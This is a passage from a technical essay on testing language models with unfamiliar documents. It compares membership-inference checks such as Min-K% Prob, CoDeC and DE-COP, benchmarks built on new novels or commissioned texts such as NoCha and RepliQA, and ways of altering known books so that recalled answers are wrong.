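Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, so S contains two. A model that has trained on the sentence might assign those two tokens probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, and the other eight 0.5 each. The score is then (ln 0.05 + ln 0.10)/2 = (−3.00 − 2.30)/2 = −2.65. A model that has never seen the sentence might assign the same two tokens 0.001 and 0.01, and the other eight 0.5 again, for a score of (−6.91 − 4.61)/2 = −5.76. With a threshold of −4, the tester would classify the sentence correctly for both models. The scores differ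 by 3.1, whereas averages over all ten tokens would differ by 0.6.

Researchers usually grade such methods by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles. It reached 0.88 at separating passages of 50 books that ChatGPT had memorized from passages of 50 books published in 2023. Shi and colleagues then applied it to GPT-3 and 100 copyrighted books from the Books3 collection. The method flagged more than half of the passages in nearly 90 percent of the books.

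### Old texts and new texts

In both tests, the texts from the training data were older than the others. The WikiMIA articles that the models had supposedly seen dated from before 2017, and the unseen ones described events from 2023 or later. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how much this age difference matters by building classifiers that beat these attacks without using a language model.

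One of these blind classifiers checked only the latest date mentioned in each Wikipedia article. It identified 52 percent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the newer ones. Another, which used only the words in the article, identified 94.7 percent at the same error rate. The best published method with access to a model identified 43.2 percent. On the book passages, a classifier using only the words had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.88 for Min-K% Prob. Its AUC was still 0.80 when no author appeared in both the training and test passages.

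Blind classifiers beat the published methods on all eight datasets in the study. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, also found large differences between the supposedly seen and unseen texts in all six datasets it examined. Min-K% Prob might still detect a real effect of training, but these datasets can't show whether it does.

Duan and colleagues ran a fairer test on Pythia, a family of models trained on all of the Pile except a part its creators had set aside. They tried five methods, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. On the collection as a whole, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.52 for the largest model. The researchers suggest that the methods did poorly because the models were trained on most texts only about once, among billions of tokens, and because the unseen texts shared many phrases with the training data.

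*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) objects more generally that proving a model trained on a text requires knowing how often the method would give such a high score if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that requires comparison texts that differ from the suspect text only in having been left out of training, and nobody has a set of such texts for a published novel. The argument seems right and would matter a great deal in a copyright case, but it matters less to someone choosing a test document, who can reject a suspicious book and use another. The greater danger there is a low score for a book that the model does know.

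Later studies tried to answer these objections with better comparisons. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many extra models to estimate how probable a text normally is. Their method did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues matched seen and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. A classifier that used only the words then scored 0.50, which is chance level, as it should be after matching. The best of 18 membership inference methods reached 0.68, and Min-K% Prob reached 0.66. Without the matching, some scores rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42, so a poor comparison can also hide a real effect.

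*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) is the most convincing study because it randomized which documents the model saw. The team formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, after discarding 156 candidates that shared 40 or more consecutive words with the existing training data. A coin flip determined which document in each pair went into the training data. The team then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with those documents included, and compared the resulting model with the original.

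For documents the model had seen once, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.527, hardly better than guessing. Comparing each document's probability under the two models raised the AUC to 0.767, although a tester outside the experiment would not have such a perfect comparison model. Even with that model, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unseen documents caught only 3.8 percent of the seen ones. At that threshold, if 5 percent of the documents checked had been in the training data, five out of six flagged documents would be ones the model had not seen.

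The results were much better for groups of documents. Averaging the scores of ten documents raised the AUC to 0.949, and averaging twenty raised it to 0.990. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a group. Detection also improved when the training data repeated a document. The comparison caught 79 percent of scientific papers that appeared eight times, at the same 1 percent error rate, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Famous novels are widely copied and quoted, so they should be easier to detect than a document that appeared once.

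Banaei and colleagues also found that training a model on some scientific papers made other papers more probable, including ones not in its training data. This shift was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a paper itself (0.042 compared with 0.023 in average log-probability per token), and using more passages won't remove it. A new crime novel could similarly get a higher probability from a model trained on hundreds of others, so the comparison texts should come from the same genre.

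### Comparing a text with itself

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), a method that needs no matched texts because it compares the model with itself. It works on a collection of texts or on a single book cut into 600-character chunks.

1. Calculate the average log-probability of the tokens in one chunk.
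2. Put another random chunk of the same book in front of it and calculate the average again, counting only the tokens of the original chunk.
3. Subtract the first average from the second.
4. Repeat this for every chunk. The score is the share of chunks that became less probable.

If 870 out of 1,000 chunks became less probable, for example, the score would be 87 percent.

A chunk from an unfamiliar novel gives the model some of the characters' names and a sample of the style, which usually makes the next chunk easier to predict. A model that has learned the novel gains little from the earlier chunk, and the extra text may disrupt its memory of the exact wording. The researchers' experiments support this intuition but don't prove it.

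Nearly all the training datasets in their study had CoDeC scores above 80 percent, and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60. They consider scores between 60 and 80 ambiguous. CoDeC had an AUC of 0.999 for distinguishing whole training datasets from unseen ones, compared with 0.785 for Min-K% Prob. Its scores were stable with as few as 100 chunks.

The objection by Das and colleagues applies here too, because the unseen datasets were newer and often of a different kind, such as school mathematics problems and product reviews. A second experiment is more persuasive because it compares scores for the same text, so age and style can't explain the change. Zawalski and colleagues trained four models further on chosen datasets, and the score for each dataset rose above 90 percent. But concentrated training on one dataset leaves a much stronger trace than a single appearance among trillions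 of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects a book that the model saw once.

A high score also doesn't prove that the model trained on the book. A model trained on some questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, also had high scores on MMLU questions it had not seen. A model that knew a novelist's earlier books might get a high score on the latest one. *Colonial Memories*, a memoir that Project Gutenberg added in 2025, was among the highest-scoring unseen texts. The researchers attribute this to its similarity to other Gutenberg books in the training data. But the memoir first appeared in 1904, so the models might also have learned parts of it elsewhere.

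A low score from a large model is hard to interpret. Scores tended to fall as models grew, and one model with 253 billion parameters scored below 20 percent on every benchmark. Zawalski and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models depend less on memorization. But other studies have found that larger models can recall more of well-known books, so perhaps the extra chunk interferes less with their recall. It might also help them identify the book, which would lower the score too.

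CoDeC fails completely on some chat models. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored above 99 percent on everything because it tended to end the text and start a conversation. Running CoDeC on a few new books first would expose this problem.

### Tests that need only the model's replies

In a verbatim continuation test, the model gets the beginning of a passage and must continue it word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) supplies 25 tokens and checks the next 25. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave commercial models 32 or 50 tokens and accepted any continuation more than 80 percent similar to the original.

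ChatGPT continued only 1.4 percent of passages from older books after 32 tokens, and Claude 2.1 continued 8 percent. Neither continued any passage from a recent book. Continuing a passage is therefore strong evidence that a model has learned it, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that it hasn't, especially since many commercial models refuse to recite copyrighted text. By contrast, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce all of it.

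A model can easily continue some passages without having seen them. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as the days of December and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. A tester should use ordinary narration from the middle of a chapter and avoid lists, famous quotations and repeated phrases.

Recognizing a passage is easier than reciting it. In the DE-COP test, the model has to pick the real passage from a set that also contains three paraphrases. Models often pick an option because of its position, so the test presents each set in all 24 possible orders, which gives 720 answers for 30 passages from a book. Duarte and colleagues then compare the share of correct answers with the model's results on books that are too new for it to have seen.

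On the older books, ChatGPT chose correctly 72 percent of the time and Claude 2.1 73 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the models seem to have recognized about 63 and 65 percent of the passages. On a version of the name cloze with the same books, they filled in 31 and 39 percent of the blanks correctly. For five models whose probabilities were available, DE-COP averaged an AUC of 0.92 and Min-K% Prob averaged 0.84.

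These results again come from comparing old books with new ones. Das and colleagues expected this set of books to have the same flaw as the others, but did not test it. Duarte and colleagues had ten people try the task. The participants did slightly better than guessing overall, and scored higher on the new books than on the old ones. This makes it unlikely that the original passages were easier to spot in the older books. But the check was small, and some participants were not native English speakers and may have found the older prose harder. A language model might also be better than people at noticing that a paraphrase of a Victorian sentence sounds modern.

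The paraphrasing model should come from a different developer than the model being tested, because the tested model may partly be recognizing its own family's style. Claude 2.1's AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.884 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of an earlier version of Claude.

DE-COP depends heavily on having many passages. When *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) used it to classify single passages for GPT-3.5, the three reported scores were only about 58 to 63 percent.

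### From a known text to a recalled answer

None of these methods shows where a particular answer came from. A model can have learned a book well and still have to work out the answer to a question about it. It can also have learned the ending from a study guide, even if it fails every test of the book's wording.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, show that a model's exposure to a text and its recall of that text can differ widely. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems and solutions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. This is a clear case of answer contamination. The models had to write out their solutions instead of choosing from a list.

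With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. But even one copy made the correct solutions more probable than the researchers projected they would be after any amount of training on clean data. A method that relies on token probabilities could therefore detect training that had no visible effect on the answers.

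The high scores depended entirely on memory. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, also disrupted recall and cut the highest scores by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions, because one wrong token can make the model stop reproducing the memorized text.

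The figure of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to questions about books. The largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and could solve almost nothing by itself. A larger model may need fewer copies. Also, the answer to a question about a novel is usually a name or a letter, which is much easier to remember than a page of algebra.

Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded test items can raise a more capable model's scores, even on questions it has not seen. They trained Olmo 3 7B on semantic duplicates of half of the MuSR problems. Its accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on that half, and by just as much on the other half. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed four duplicates of each problem into 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher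 on the unseen half than versions trained without the duplicates.

These gains can't come from recalling the answers, because the model had not trained on duplicates of the other half. It must have learned something about how MuSR problems work. The size of the effect is less certain, because the "realistic" rate of duplicates came from the MBPP programming problems, while MuSR had none in the data searched. Part of Olmo 3's advantage also came from the version without duplicates getting worse during training. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates either barely helped or did harm.

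Still, the result suggests that a model trained on thousands of published questions about other novels may do better on new questions of the same type, even if it has never seen the book they are about. Checking whether the model has learned the book would not detect this effect. A tester can estimate it by including questions in a different style about the same documents.

A tester also has more evidence about whether a model knows a whole novel than about whether it remembers one detail. A novel of 100,000 words contains about 1,000 passages of 100 words, so the tester can combine many weak signals. Suppose a model picks the real passage in 40 out of 100 DE-COP items, with the options in each item shown in one random order. Guessing would give 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. But a question about who delivered a letter gives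 the tester only one answer, and with two options a guess is right half of the time. The tester can therefore be almost certain that a model knows the novel but unable to tell whether it remembered who delivered the letter.

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-gram search | Training data | The data contains copies of the text or long quotations from it | The data may contain translations, paraphrases or summaries |
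| Search for semantic duplicates | Training data | The data contains the same content in other words | The search may have missed duplicates, or covered only part of the data |
| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities | The text is unusually predictable, perhaps because the model trained on it or on similar texts | The model may have seen the text, especially if only once |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | The model has probably learned this text or closely related ones | A large model may know the text anyway |
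| Verbatim continuation | Replies only | The model has almost certainly learned the passage, if its wording is hard to predict | The model may know the text but be unable or unwilling to recite it |
| DE-COP | Replies only | The model probably recognizes the book's wording, if it does much worse on similar new books | The model may know the plot without knowing the wording |

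## Choosing documents the model has not seen

No check can prove that a model doesn't know a famous novel, so a tester may do better to start with a document the model can't have learned. Such documents come from four main sources.

| Source | Protection against recall | Cost | Realism | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly published books | Strong for models trained earlier, weaker for sequels, retellings and nonfiction | The books, plus pay for people who have read them | High, with real prose at full length | Until models with later training cutoffs appear |
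| Obscure published texts | Uncertain, because the text may be in the training data | Often free | High, though many are old | No fixed end, but each new model needs its own check |
| Private records | Strong if they have never been online | Permission, removal of names and secure storage | Highest for an aid meant for such records | Until someone leaks them or a developer trains on them |
| Documents written for the test | Strong until release | Writers' pay for every page | Depends on the writers | Until release, or until a developer trains on them |

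Private records suit a test of an aid for contracts or case files, because the aid will be used on records like these. But other researchers can't check the results without access to the records. Private records can also become public. Emails from the energy company Enron were released during a government investigation and later included in the Pile, a dataset used to train language models.

### NoCha and other tests on new novels

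The best-known test on new novels is NoCha, which Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) describe in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. It has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens. The books include 33 published in 2023, 30 published in 2024 and four classics.

The researchers asked 23 people which recent novels they had already read, then hired them to write pairs of claims about those books. The readers earned $3 to $5 per pair, and since they already knew the books, the project didn't have to pay for the eight to ten hours it takes to read one. Collecting and checking the claims cost $3,330, and running the commercial models cost about $8,000 more.

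Each pair has one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. An example on the NoCha website comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens. The false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is a cure for a poison, as a reader who has followed the plot knows.

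The model gets the whole book and one claim at a time, and earns credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-4o judged 76.7 percent of individual claims correctly, but only 55.8 percent of pairs. The published counts imply that it gave both claims the same label in 258 of the 273 pairs it failed. Scoring each claim separately would have given it half credit for those pairs.

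The rule guards against guessing and against a tendency to favor "true" or "false". A model that remembered the event would still get both claims right, so only the books' dates guard against recall.

| Model | Pairs correct, all books it could process | Pairs correct, the 354 pairs that all six models answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
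| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 34.2% | 35.0% |

The open-weight models all scored below 25 percent. Other readers of the same books judged 152 of the claims and agreed with the original labels 97 percent of the time.

Readers also marked how much of the book someone would need to judge each of 121 pairs. The six commercial models got 59.8 percent right when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6 percent when the evidence was a longer passage, and 41.6 percent when it was spread across the book. Only 15 pairs were in the first group, so the 59.8 percent figure is rough.

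Some correct answers also came with faulty explanations. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read. Among correctly labeled claims, the explanation contained an error 17 percent of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 22 percent for GPT-4o and 66 percent for Gemini Flash 1.5.

All of these models are now obsolete. In February 2025, Pham, Chang and Iyyer reported in *CLIPPER* that OpenAI's o1-preview led NoCha with 67.4 percent. Later models are probably much better. On Fiction.liveBench, another test on long fiction, o3 scored 100 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6 percent with 128,000 tokens of text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. But that test is small. The research group Epoch AI counted 36 questions about 30 stories. The stories also come from a public writing website, so a perfect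 score doesn't show whether a model read them in the test or recalled them from training.

The four classics in NoCha allow a rough comparison of known and new books. Only *The Great Gatsby* was short enough for GPT-4o, which judged 11 of the book's 15 pairs correctly (73 percent), compared with 55 percent on the new books. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on the classics, at 23 percent compared with 42 percent. Claude 3 Opus scored about the same on both. Four books are too few to show how much recall helps, but knowing a classic doesn't guarantee a good score on detailed claims about it.

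Familiarity can mislead people too. One reader got a claim about *Gatsby* wrong by confusing the novel with the film. This confusion was not possible with the new novels, because none had been made into a film yet.

Karpinska and colleagues keep the claims about new books private because the books are in copyright and developers might train on the claims. They publish only the 63 pairs about the classics, so a NoCha score reported by anyone else may be for the books that models know best. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this public sample to test a system that gives a model a summary of the book along with selected passages. The paper's best system judged between 49 and 56 percent of the pairs correctly, but this result is not comparable with the scores in the table.

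Two related projects used new books to study summaries. *BooookScore* (2023) examined the coherence of summaries of 100 recent books. Its annotators marked problems such as a character who appears without introduction. They could do this without reading the book, which makes new books cheap to use, but they couldn't tell whether a detail came from the text or from the model's memory. *FABLES* (2024) checked 3,158 claims in model-written summaries of 26 recent books against the judgment of people who had read the books. This cost more per book, but the readers could catch details that weren't in the book. NoCha found its readers the same way.

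### Documents written for the test

In *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) avoided published texts by hiring a company whose writers in India invented 17,954 documents about imaginary people, places and events, such as a ransomware attack on a fictional university. Other workers wrote five questions about each document, 89,770 in all. None of this had been on the web before.

The question writers saw only an automatic summary, so about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document. These questions test whether the model will say so, as it should, or make up an answer.

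Workers on RepliQA earned a total of 620 rupees (a little over $7) per document, or about $1.50 per question. The whole collection cost roughly $130,000 before the company's own fee. The documents average about 970 words, so RepliQA tests whether a model uses an unfamiliar text but not whether it can handle a long one. Paying writers to invent 100,000-word novels would cost far more.

Monteiro and colleagues compared RepliQA with TriviaQA, an older public dataset whose documents come from Wikipedia. Their main measure is the percentage of words in the official answer that also appear in the model's reply.

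| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without | RepliQA, with document | RepliQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |

The most informative runs left out the documents. Removing the Wikipedia articles barely lowered the models' TriviaQA scores and raised GPT-4o's, so TriviaQA scores are almost no evidence of how well a model reads. The models did need the documents to do well on RepliQA.

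Monteiro and colleagues also suggest that the lower scores on RepliQA when models are given the documents show how much models rely on memory. This is less convincing because TriviaQA's answers are mostly short, while many of RepliQA's are whole sentences, and a model can answer correctly without using all the same words. GPT-4o's answer exactly matched the official one 77 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 26 percent on RepliQA, so some of the 26-point drop in its main score must come from wording.

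The measure also rewards long replies, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 34.7 without the documents doesn't mean it knew a third of the answers. For example, when asked what a fictional Dr. Moreno had noted about sleep and mental health, it gave a long, general reply that mentioned depression and anxiety, which happened to be in the official answer. On F1, which penalizes extra words, its score without the documents falls to 11.8.

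One of the study's more surprising conclusions is that GPT-3.5 would probably do better than GPT-4o on private documents. This conclusion seems to depend on a measure that favors wordy models. When given the documents, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 61.9 and GPT-3.5 had 33.3.

Invented documents can also contain real facts. One RepliQA question is what a banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore. The answer is death, as in real folklore, and GPT-3.5 could give it from memory. Testing the model without the documents will identify most questions it can answer this way.

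A more serious problem is that some of the writers may have used a chatbot. The company denied it, and an automatic detector was inconclusive. But 25 documents end with a bracketed note explaining that the user or the instructions asked for no conclusion, and about 130 contain unfilled placeholders such as "[Your Company]". Monteiro and colleagues draw no conclusion from this. The notes strongly resemble chatbot output, although they appear in a small share of the collection. If writers did use a commercial chatbot, its developer received those documents before the test began. A tester who commissions documents should therefore ask for drafts and notes as well as the finished text.

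### Old novels that few people discuss

In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) used the easiest method. They drew 40 novels at random from 6,219 out-of-copyright works on Project Gutenberg, keeping those with clear chapters and a single story. A random choice mostly avoids famous books, but the texts are online and any model may have trained on them.

*Too Long, Didn't Model* tested seven models from 2025. Each had to summarize every novel in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story. In place of official answers, the researchers used each model's own combined results from processing the chapters one at a time, and measured how closely its answers about the whole novel matched them. They concluded that none of the models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, and the published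 version (2026) repeats this.

Hamilton and colleagues checked for recall by giving the models only the novel's title and author. Scores for character locations fell to near zero, summary scores fell by about a third, and time estimates were as good as with the novel itself. In another run, shuffling the chapters lowered the location and summary scores for shorter stretches of text but had no consistent effect on the time estimates. They call this "limited evidence of memorization".

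That description fits the location task but is too reassuring about the summaries. With the full text, the summaries averaged about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while mismatched pairs of answers averaged about 0.26. A fall of a third leaves a score of roughly 0.46, almost halfway between the two. The models either knew something about these novels or could guess a good deal from the title. The time task can't measure reading if a model does equally well without the book.

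Comparing a model with itself doesn't remove the effect of recall either. Every prompt included the title and author, so a model that knew the novel could use its memory whether it was given a single chapter or the whole book. The two sets of answers would then agree more closely, and the model's understanding would appear more stable.

*CLIPPER* also used 479 books from Project Gutenberg, and Pham and colleagues report that possible exposure to them didn't affect the performance of their untrained baseline models. That is encouraging for those models, which were mostly small, but it doesn't carry over to larger ones, which generally memorize more.

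### How new documents become known

A new book protects a test only from models whose training data ends before the book appeared. Models released in 2026 have probably trained on text written after the novels in NoCha came out. Karpinska and colleagues expected this and wrote that even the safest approach needs constant updates. They had already added about ten books by the time they published the paper. RepliQA's documents came out in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025 to delay their use in training, but all five parts have now been public for about a year and a half.

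Information about a book can also be available before its publication date. Some of the NoCha readers had advance copies of novels. Reviewers get such copies too, and their reviews can reveal much of the plot before the book is on sale. Other books start as serials or fan fiction, as *Fifty Shades of Grey* did. A model with web search can find reviews it wasn't trained on, so the tester has to turn search off.

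Some new books reuse old material. NoCha includes Colm Tóibín's *Long Island*, a sequel to his 2009 novel *Brooklyn*, and a collection by Kelly Link that reworks fairy tales. Karpinska and colleagues told the readers that every claim about a book in a series must depend on having read that particular book. This rule excludes claims about who is married to whom at the start of the story. But a model can still use what it knows about the characters to guess how they will behave, as GPT-3 may have done with the *Hunger Games* prequel. New nonfiction is riskier because news reports may already have covered its events, as they had for Barack Obama's memoir. A tester who needs nonfiction should choose texts about events that left no public record.

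Testing a model on a document can also leak the document. Monteiro and colleagues treated the first part of RepliQA as potentially leaked from the day they sent it to commercial models. Some providers promise not to train on what business customers send them, and a tester should get that promise before sending anything.

### Recording dates and retiring documents

Whether a document is new depends on the model, so a tester needs dates for both.

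1. For each document, record the earliest date when any of its content could have been online, including excerpts, serial chapters, reviews and publicity. For a private or commissioned document, record when it first went to an outside company.
2. Record separately when the questions and answers first left the tester's control.
3. For each model, record the exact version and the latest date in any of its training data. Developers often state a cutoff for the main stage of training, but later stages may use newer text. If the developer doesn't give a reliable date, use the model's release date.
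4. Use a document only if its earliest date is later than the model's date. Otherwise, retire it for that model and for any later ones.
5. Keep the retired documents, and run them alongside the new ones.

Using the model's release date as the cutoff is strict, but it avoids guesswork. Karpinska and colleagues assumed that novels from May and June 2024 were too new for models released in those months, because collecting data and training a model take time. That assumption was reasonable for a gap of a few weeks but would be riskier for a book published a year before the model's release.

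The fifth step matters because a new set of documents may be easier or harder than the old one. An older model can help to separate this from recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained in 2023 scores 60 percent on novels from 2024 and 55 percent on novels from 2026. The newer novels seem to be 5 points harder. A model trained in 2025 scores 85 percent on the first set and 72 percent on the second, a drop of 13 points. Subtracting the 5 points leaves 8 that may come from recall:

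(85 − 72) − (60 − 55) = 8.

An open-weight model is the best choice for this comparison, because its developer can't withdraw or change the tester's copy.

The calculation assumes that the new set is harder by the same amount for both models, and NoCha's results show how unreliable this assumption can be. Gemini Flash 1.5 scored 37 percent on the 2023 books and 31 percent on the 2024 books, while Gemini Pro 1.5 rose from 46 to 51 percent. The two models came from the same developer at about the same time, so a difference in recall is unlikely to explain the opposite changes. An estimate of 8 points would need many books, and preferably several older models, to be reliable.

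### When unfamiliar documents differ in other ways

A model's score on unfamiliar documents may differ from its score on famous novels for reasons unrelated to memory. An obscure novel may be obscure because it is dull or badly organized, and a commissioned article may be simpler than anything a professional would publish. These differences can be large.

In NoCha, the six commercial models averaged 56 percent on historical fiction, 47 percent on contemporary fiction and 39 percent on fantasy and other speculative fiction. Nearly all of these books were new. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that a model can use its general knowledge when a story is set in the real world, but a fantasy novel has its own rules. The speculative novels were also longer on average, and the claims written about some genres may be harder. A tester who replaced Victorian novels with new fantasy could therefore see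 scores drop by 17 points and wrongly attribute the drop to the model not remembering the new books.

The way questions are written can matter even more. A model that had read outlines of old novels wrote *CLIPPER*'s test claims, whereas people wrote most of NoCha's. Qwen2.5 7B judged 51 percent of the *CLIPPER* pairs correctly and 24 percent of the NoCha pairs. Recall could explain this gap, since the *CLIPPER* books are old and NoCha's are mostly new, but the gap widened after the model was trained on *CLIPPER*'s claims about other books. It then scored 74 percent on *CLIPPER*'s test and only 32 percent on NoCha. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap after training to the claims, since NoCha's often depend on details that an outline leaves out.

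A tester can reduce these differences by matching the new documents to the old ones in genre, length and period of setting, and by having the same people write both sets of questions under the same rules. People who have read the documents should also answer both sets, since a set that is harder for them is probably harder for a model. Novels can never be matched perfectly, but a tester doesn't need a famous novel for comparison when measuring an oversight aid on unfamiliar documents. The judge's scores with and without the aid can come from the same new documents, so a dull or easy set can't by itself create a difference between the scores. It can still make the aid's benefit larger or smaller than it would be on the documents people will use.

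## Altering known documents so that recall gives the wrong answer

New novels work as test material only until models train on them, and commissioned documents are expensive. A tester can instead alter a book the model probably knows, so that an answer from memory is wrong. The changes can range from renaming the characters to adding new material about their lives.

### Telling the model not to remember

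The simplest option is to leave the text unchanged and tell the model not to use its memory. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) tested whether this works. They gave three models dialogue from television series such as *Friends*, removed the speakers' names and asked who was speaking. They told the models either to recall the names directly or to reason from relationships, events and personality traits, without retrieving who said the lines. They then repeated the task with the main characters' names replaced by Chinese ones.

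| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, no special instruction | 78.2% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Original names, told to recall | 77.5% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Original names, told to reason | 70.2% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| New names | 32.0% | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| New names, told to reason | 31.5% | 27.8% | 26.7% |

Telling the models to recall made little difference, which Jiang and Ferraro take as a sign that the models were already recalling. Telling them to reason instead lowered their scores by seven or eight points. That instruction probably reduced recall, but Jiang and Ferraro acknowledge that it may not have eliminated it. It also told the models to match the dialogue to "known characters", so they could still use everything they had memorized about Monica's personality. A tester can include such an instruction but shouldn't assume that the model follows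 it.

### Renaming the characters

The new names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 46 points, but not all of that drop comes from losing recall of the scripts. Monica in *Friends* became "Bojing", for example, and a short scene doesn't explain who Bojing is, so the new name also removes the ordinary knowledge of Monica that a viewer would use. Jiang and Ferraro tried to make up for this with character descriptions written by GPT-4, which hardly helped. The descriptions may have been confusing, because the new names for *Friends* swap the characters' genders, and the description calls Bojing "he".

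Three people also answered 100 questions, first with the original names and then with new ones. According to the paper's appendix, their accuracy changed by +0.9, −2.7 and −7.2 points, and the only person who knew the series had the largest drop. All three thought the questions were still answerable with the new names. However, they saw the same questions twice, so remembering their first answers could have hidden some of the difficulty.

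Renaming lowered scores by only three to six points on questions about *Friends* whose answers appear in the dialogue. This result is more useful for document tests, and it fits the earlier evidence that recall adds less when the passage contains the answer.

Renaming does not remove all recall either. With the new names, the models did better when told to recall than when given no special instruction. The researchers had renamed only the main characters, so the models may have recognized the series from the minor ones. The tests on translated novels showed that names are strong cues, but the plot is a cue too. GPT-3 still wrote "Voldemort" after Wu and colleagues had renamed him.

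To test models on whole novels, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *∞Bench* (also written InfiniteBench), replaced prominent names, such as those of the main characters, with unrelated ones. They made the same changes in the questions and answers, and called the altered texts "fake novels". They left some new or little-known novels unchanged because models couldn't identify them. They didn't compare scores before and after renaming, so their results don't show how much recall it prevented.

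A later check suggests that altering the novels didn't prevent enough recall. *PRELUDE* reports that GPT-4o scored 77 percent on about 100 of the multiple-choice questions without the novels, when guessing would give 25 percent. In the original study, GPT-4 scored only 67 percent with the novels, although it was an older model and the longest books didn't fit in its context window. Some of GPT-4o's correct answers may have come from options that were easy to rule out, but a test on which a model can score 77 percent without the text is a poor measure of reading.

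*WHODUNIT* (2025) tests whether models can name the culprit in published mystery stories, including versions with the characters renamed. GPT-4o named the right culprit in 84 percent of the stories, and renaming lowered this by only about 1 to 3 percent, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). GPT-4o may have read the passage in which the detective reveals the culprit. Renaming makes a remembered name wrong but doesn't change the plot, so GPT-4o may instead have remembered that the stepfather did it and looked up his new name.

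### Changing a fact

To make a remembered plot wrong, the tester has to change what happens. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of change to facts in existing question sets. Annotators chose key words or phrases and replaced them with substitutes of their own throughout the question, the answer and the documents. They then reread the altered text and revised the substitutes until nothing conflicted.

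On questions based on Wikipedia, altering the documents lowered the models' scores when they answered without seeing them. Yi-6B fell from 16.1 to 6.1 out of 100, and ChatGLM3-6B fell from 12.2 to 5.0. This confirms that remembered answers earned less credit, but it does not show that the models read more carefully when they had the documents.

Replacing words is harder in a story, because one event leads to others. *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts a model to create altered passages as training data. The model must replace the old answer and any references that depend on it grammatically, and leave everything else unchanged. That can work for a paragraph about someone's birthplace, but in a novel it would leave events that no longer make sense.

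Suppose a model has learned the following invented story, and the tester moves the hidden will from the church clock to the church organ.

| Chapter | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs. Harrow hides her husband's will in the church clock. | She hides it in the church organ. |
| 3 | The papers jam the clock, which stops at ten past four. | The papers block a pipe, and the organ loses its lowest note. |
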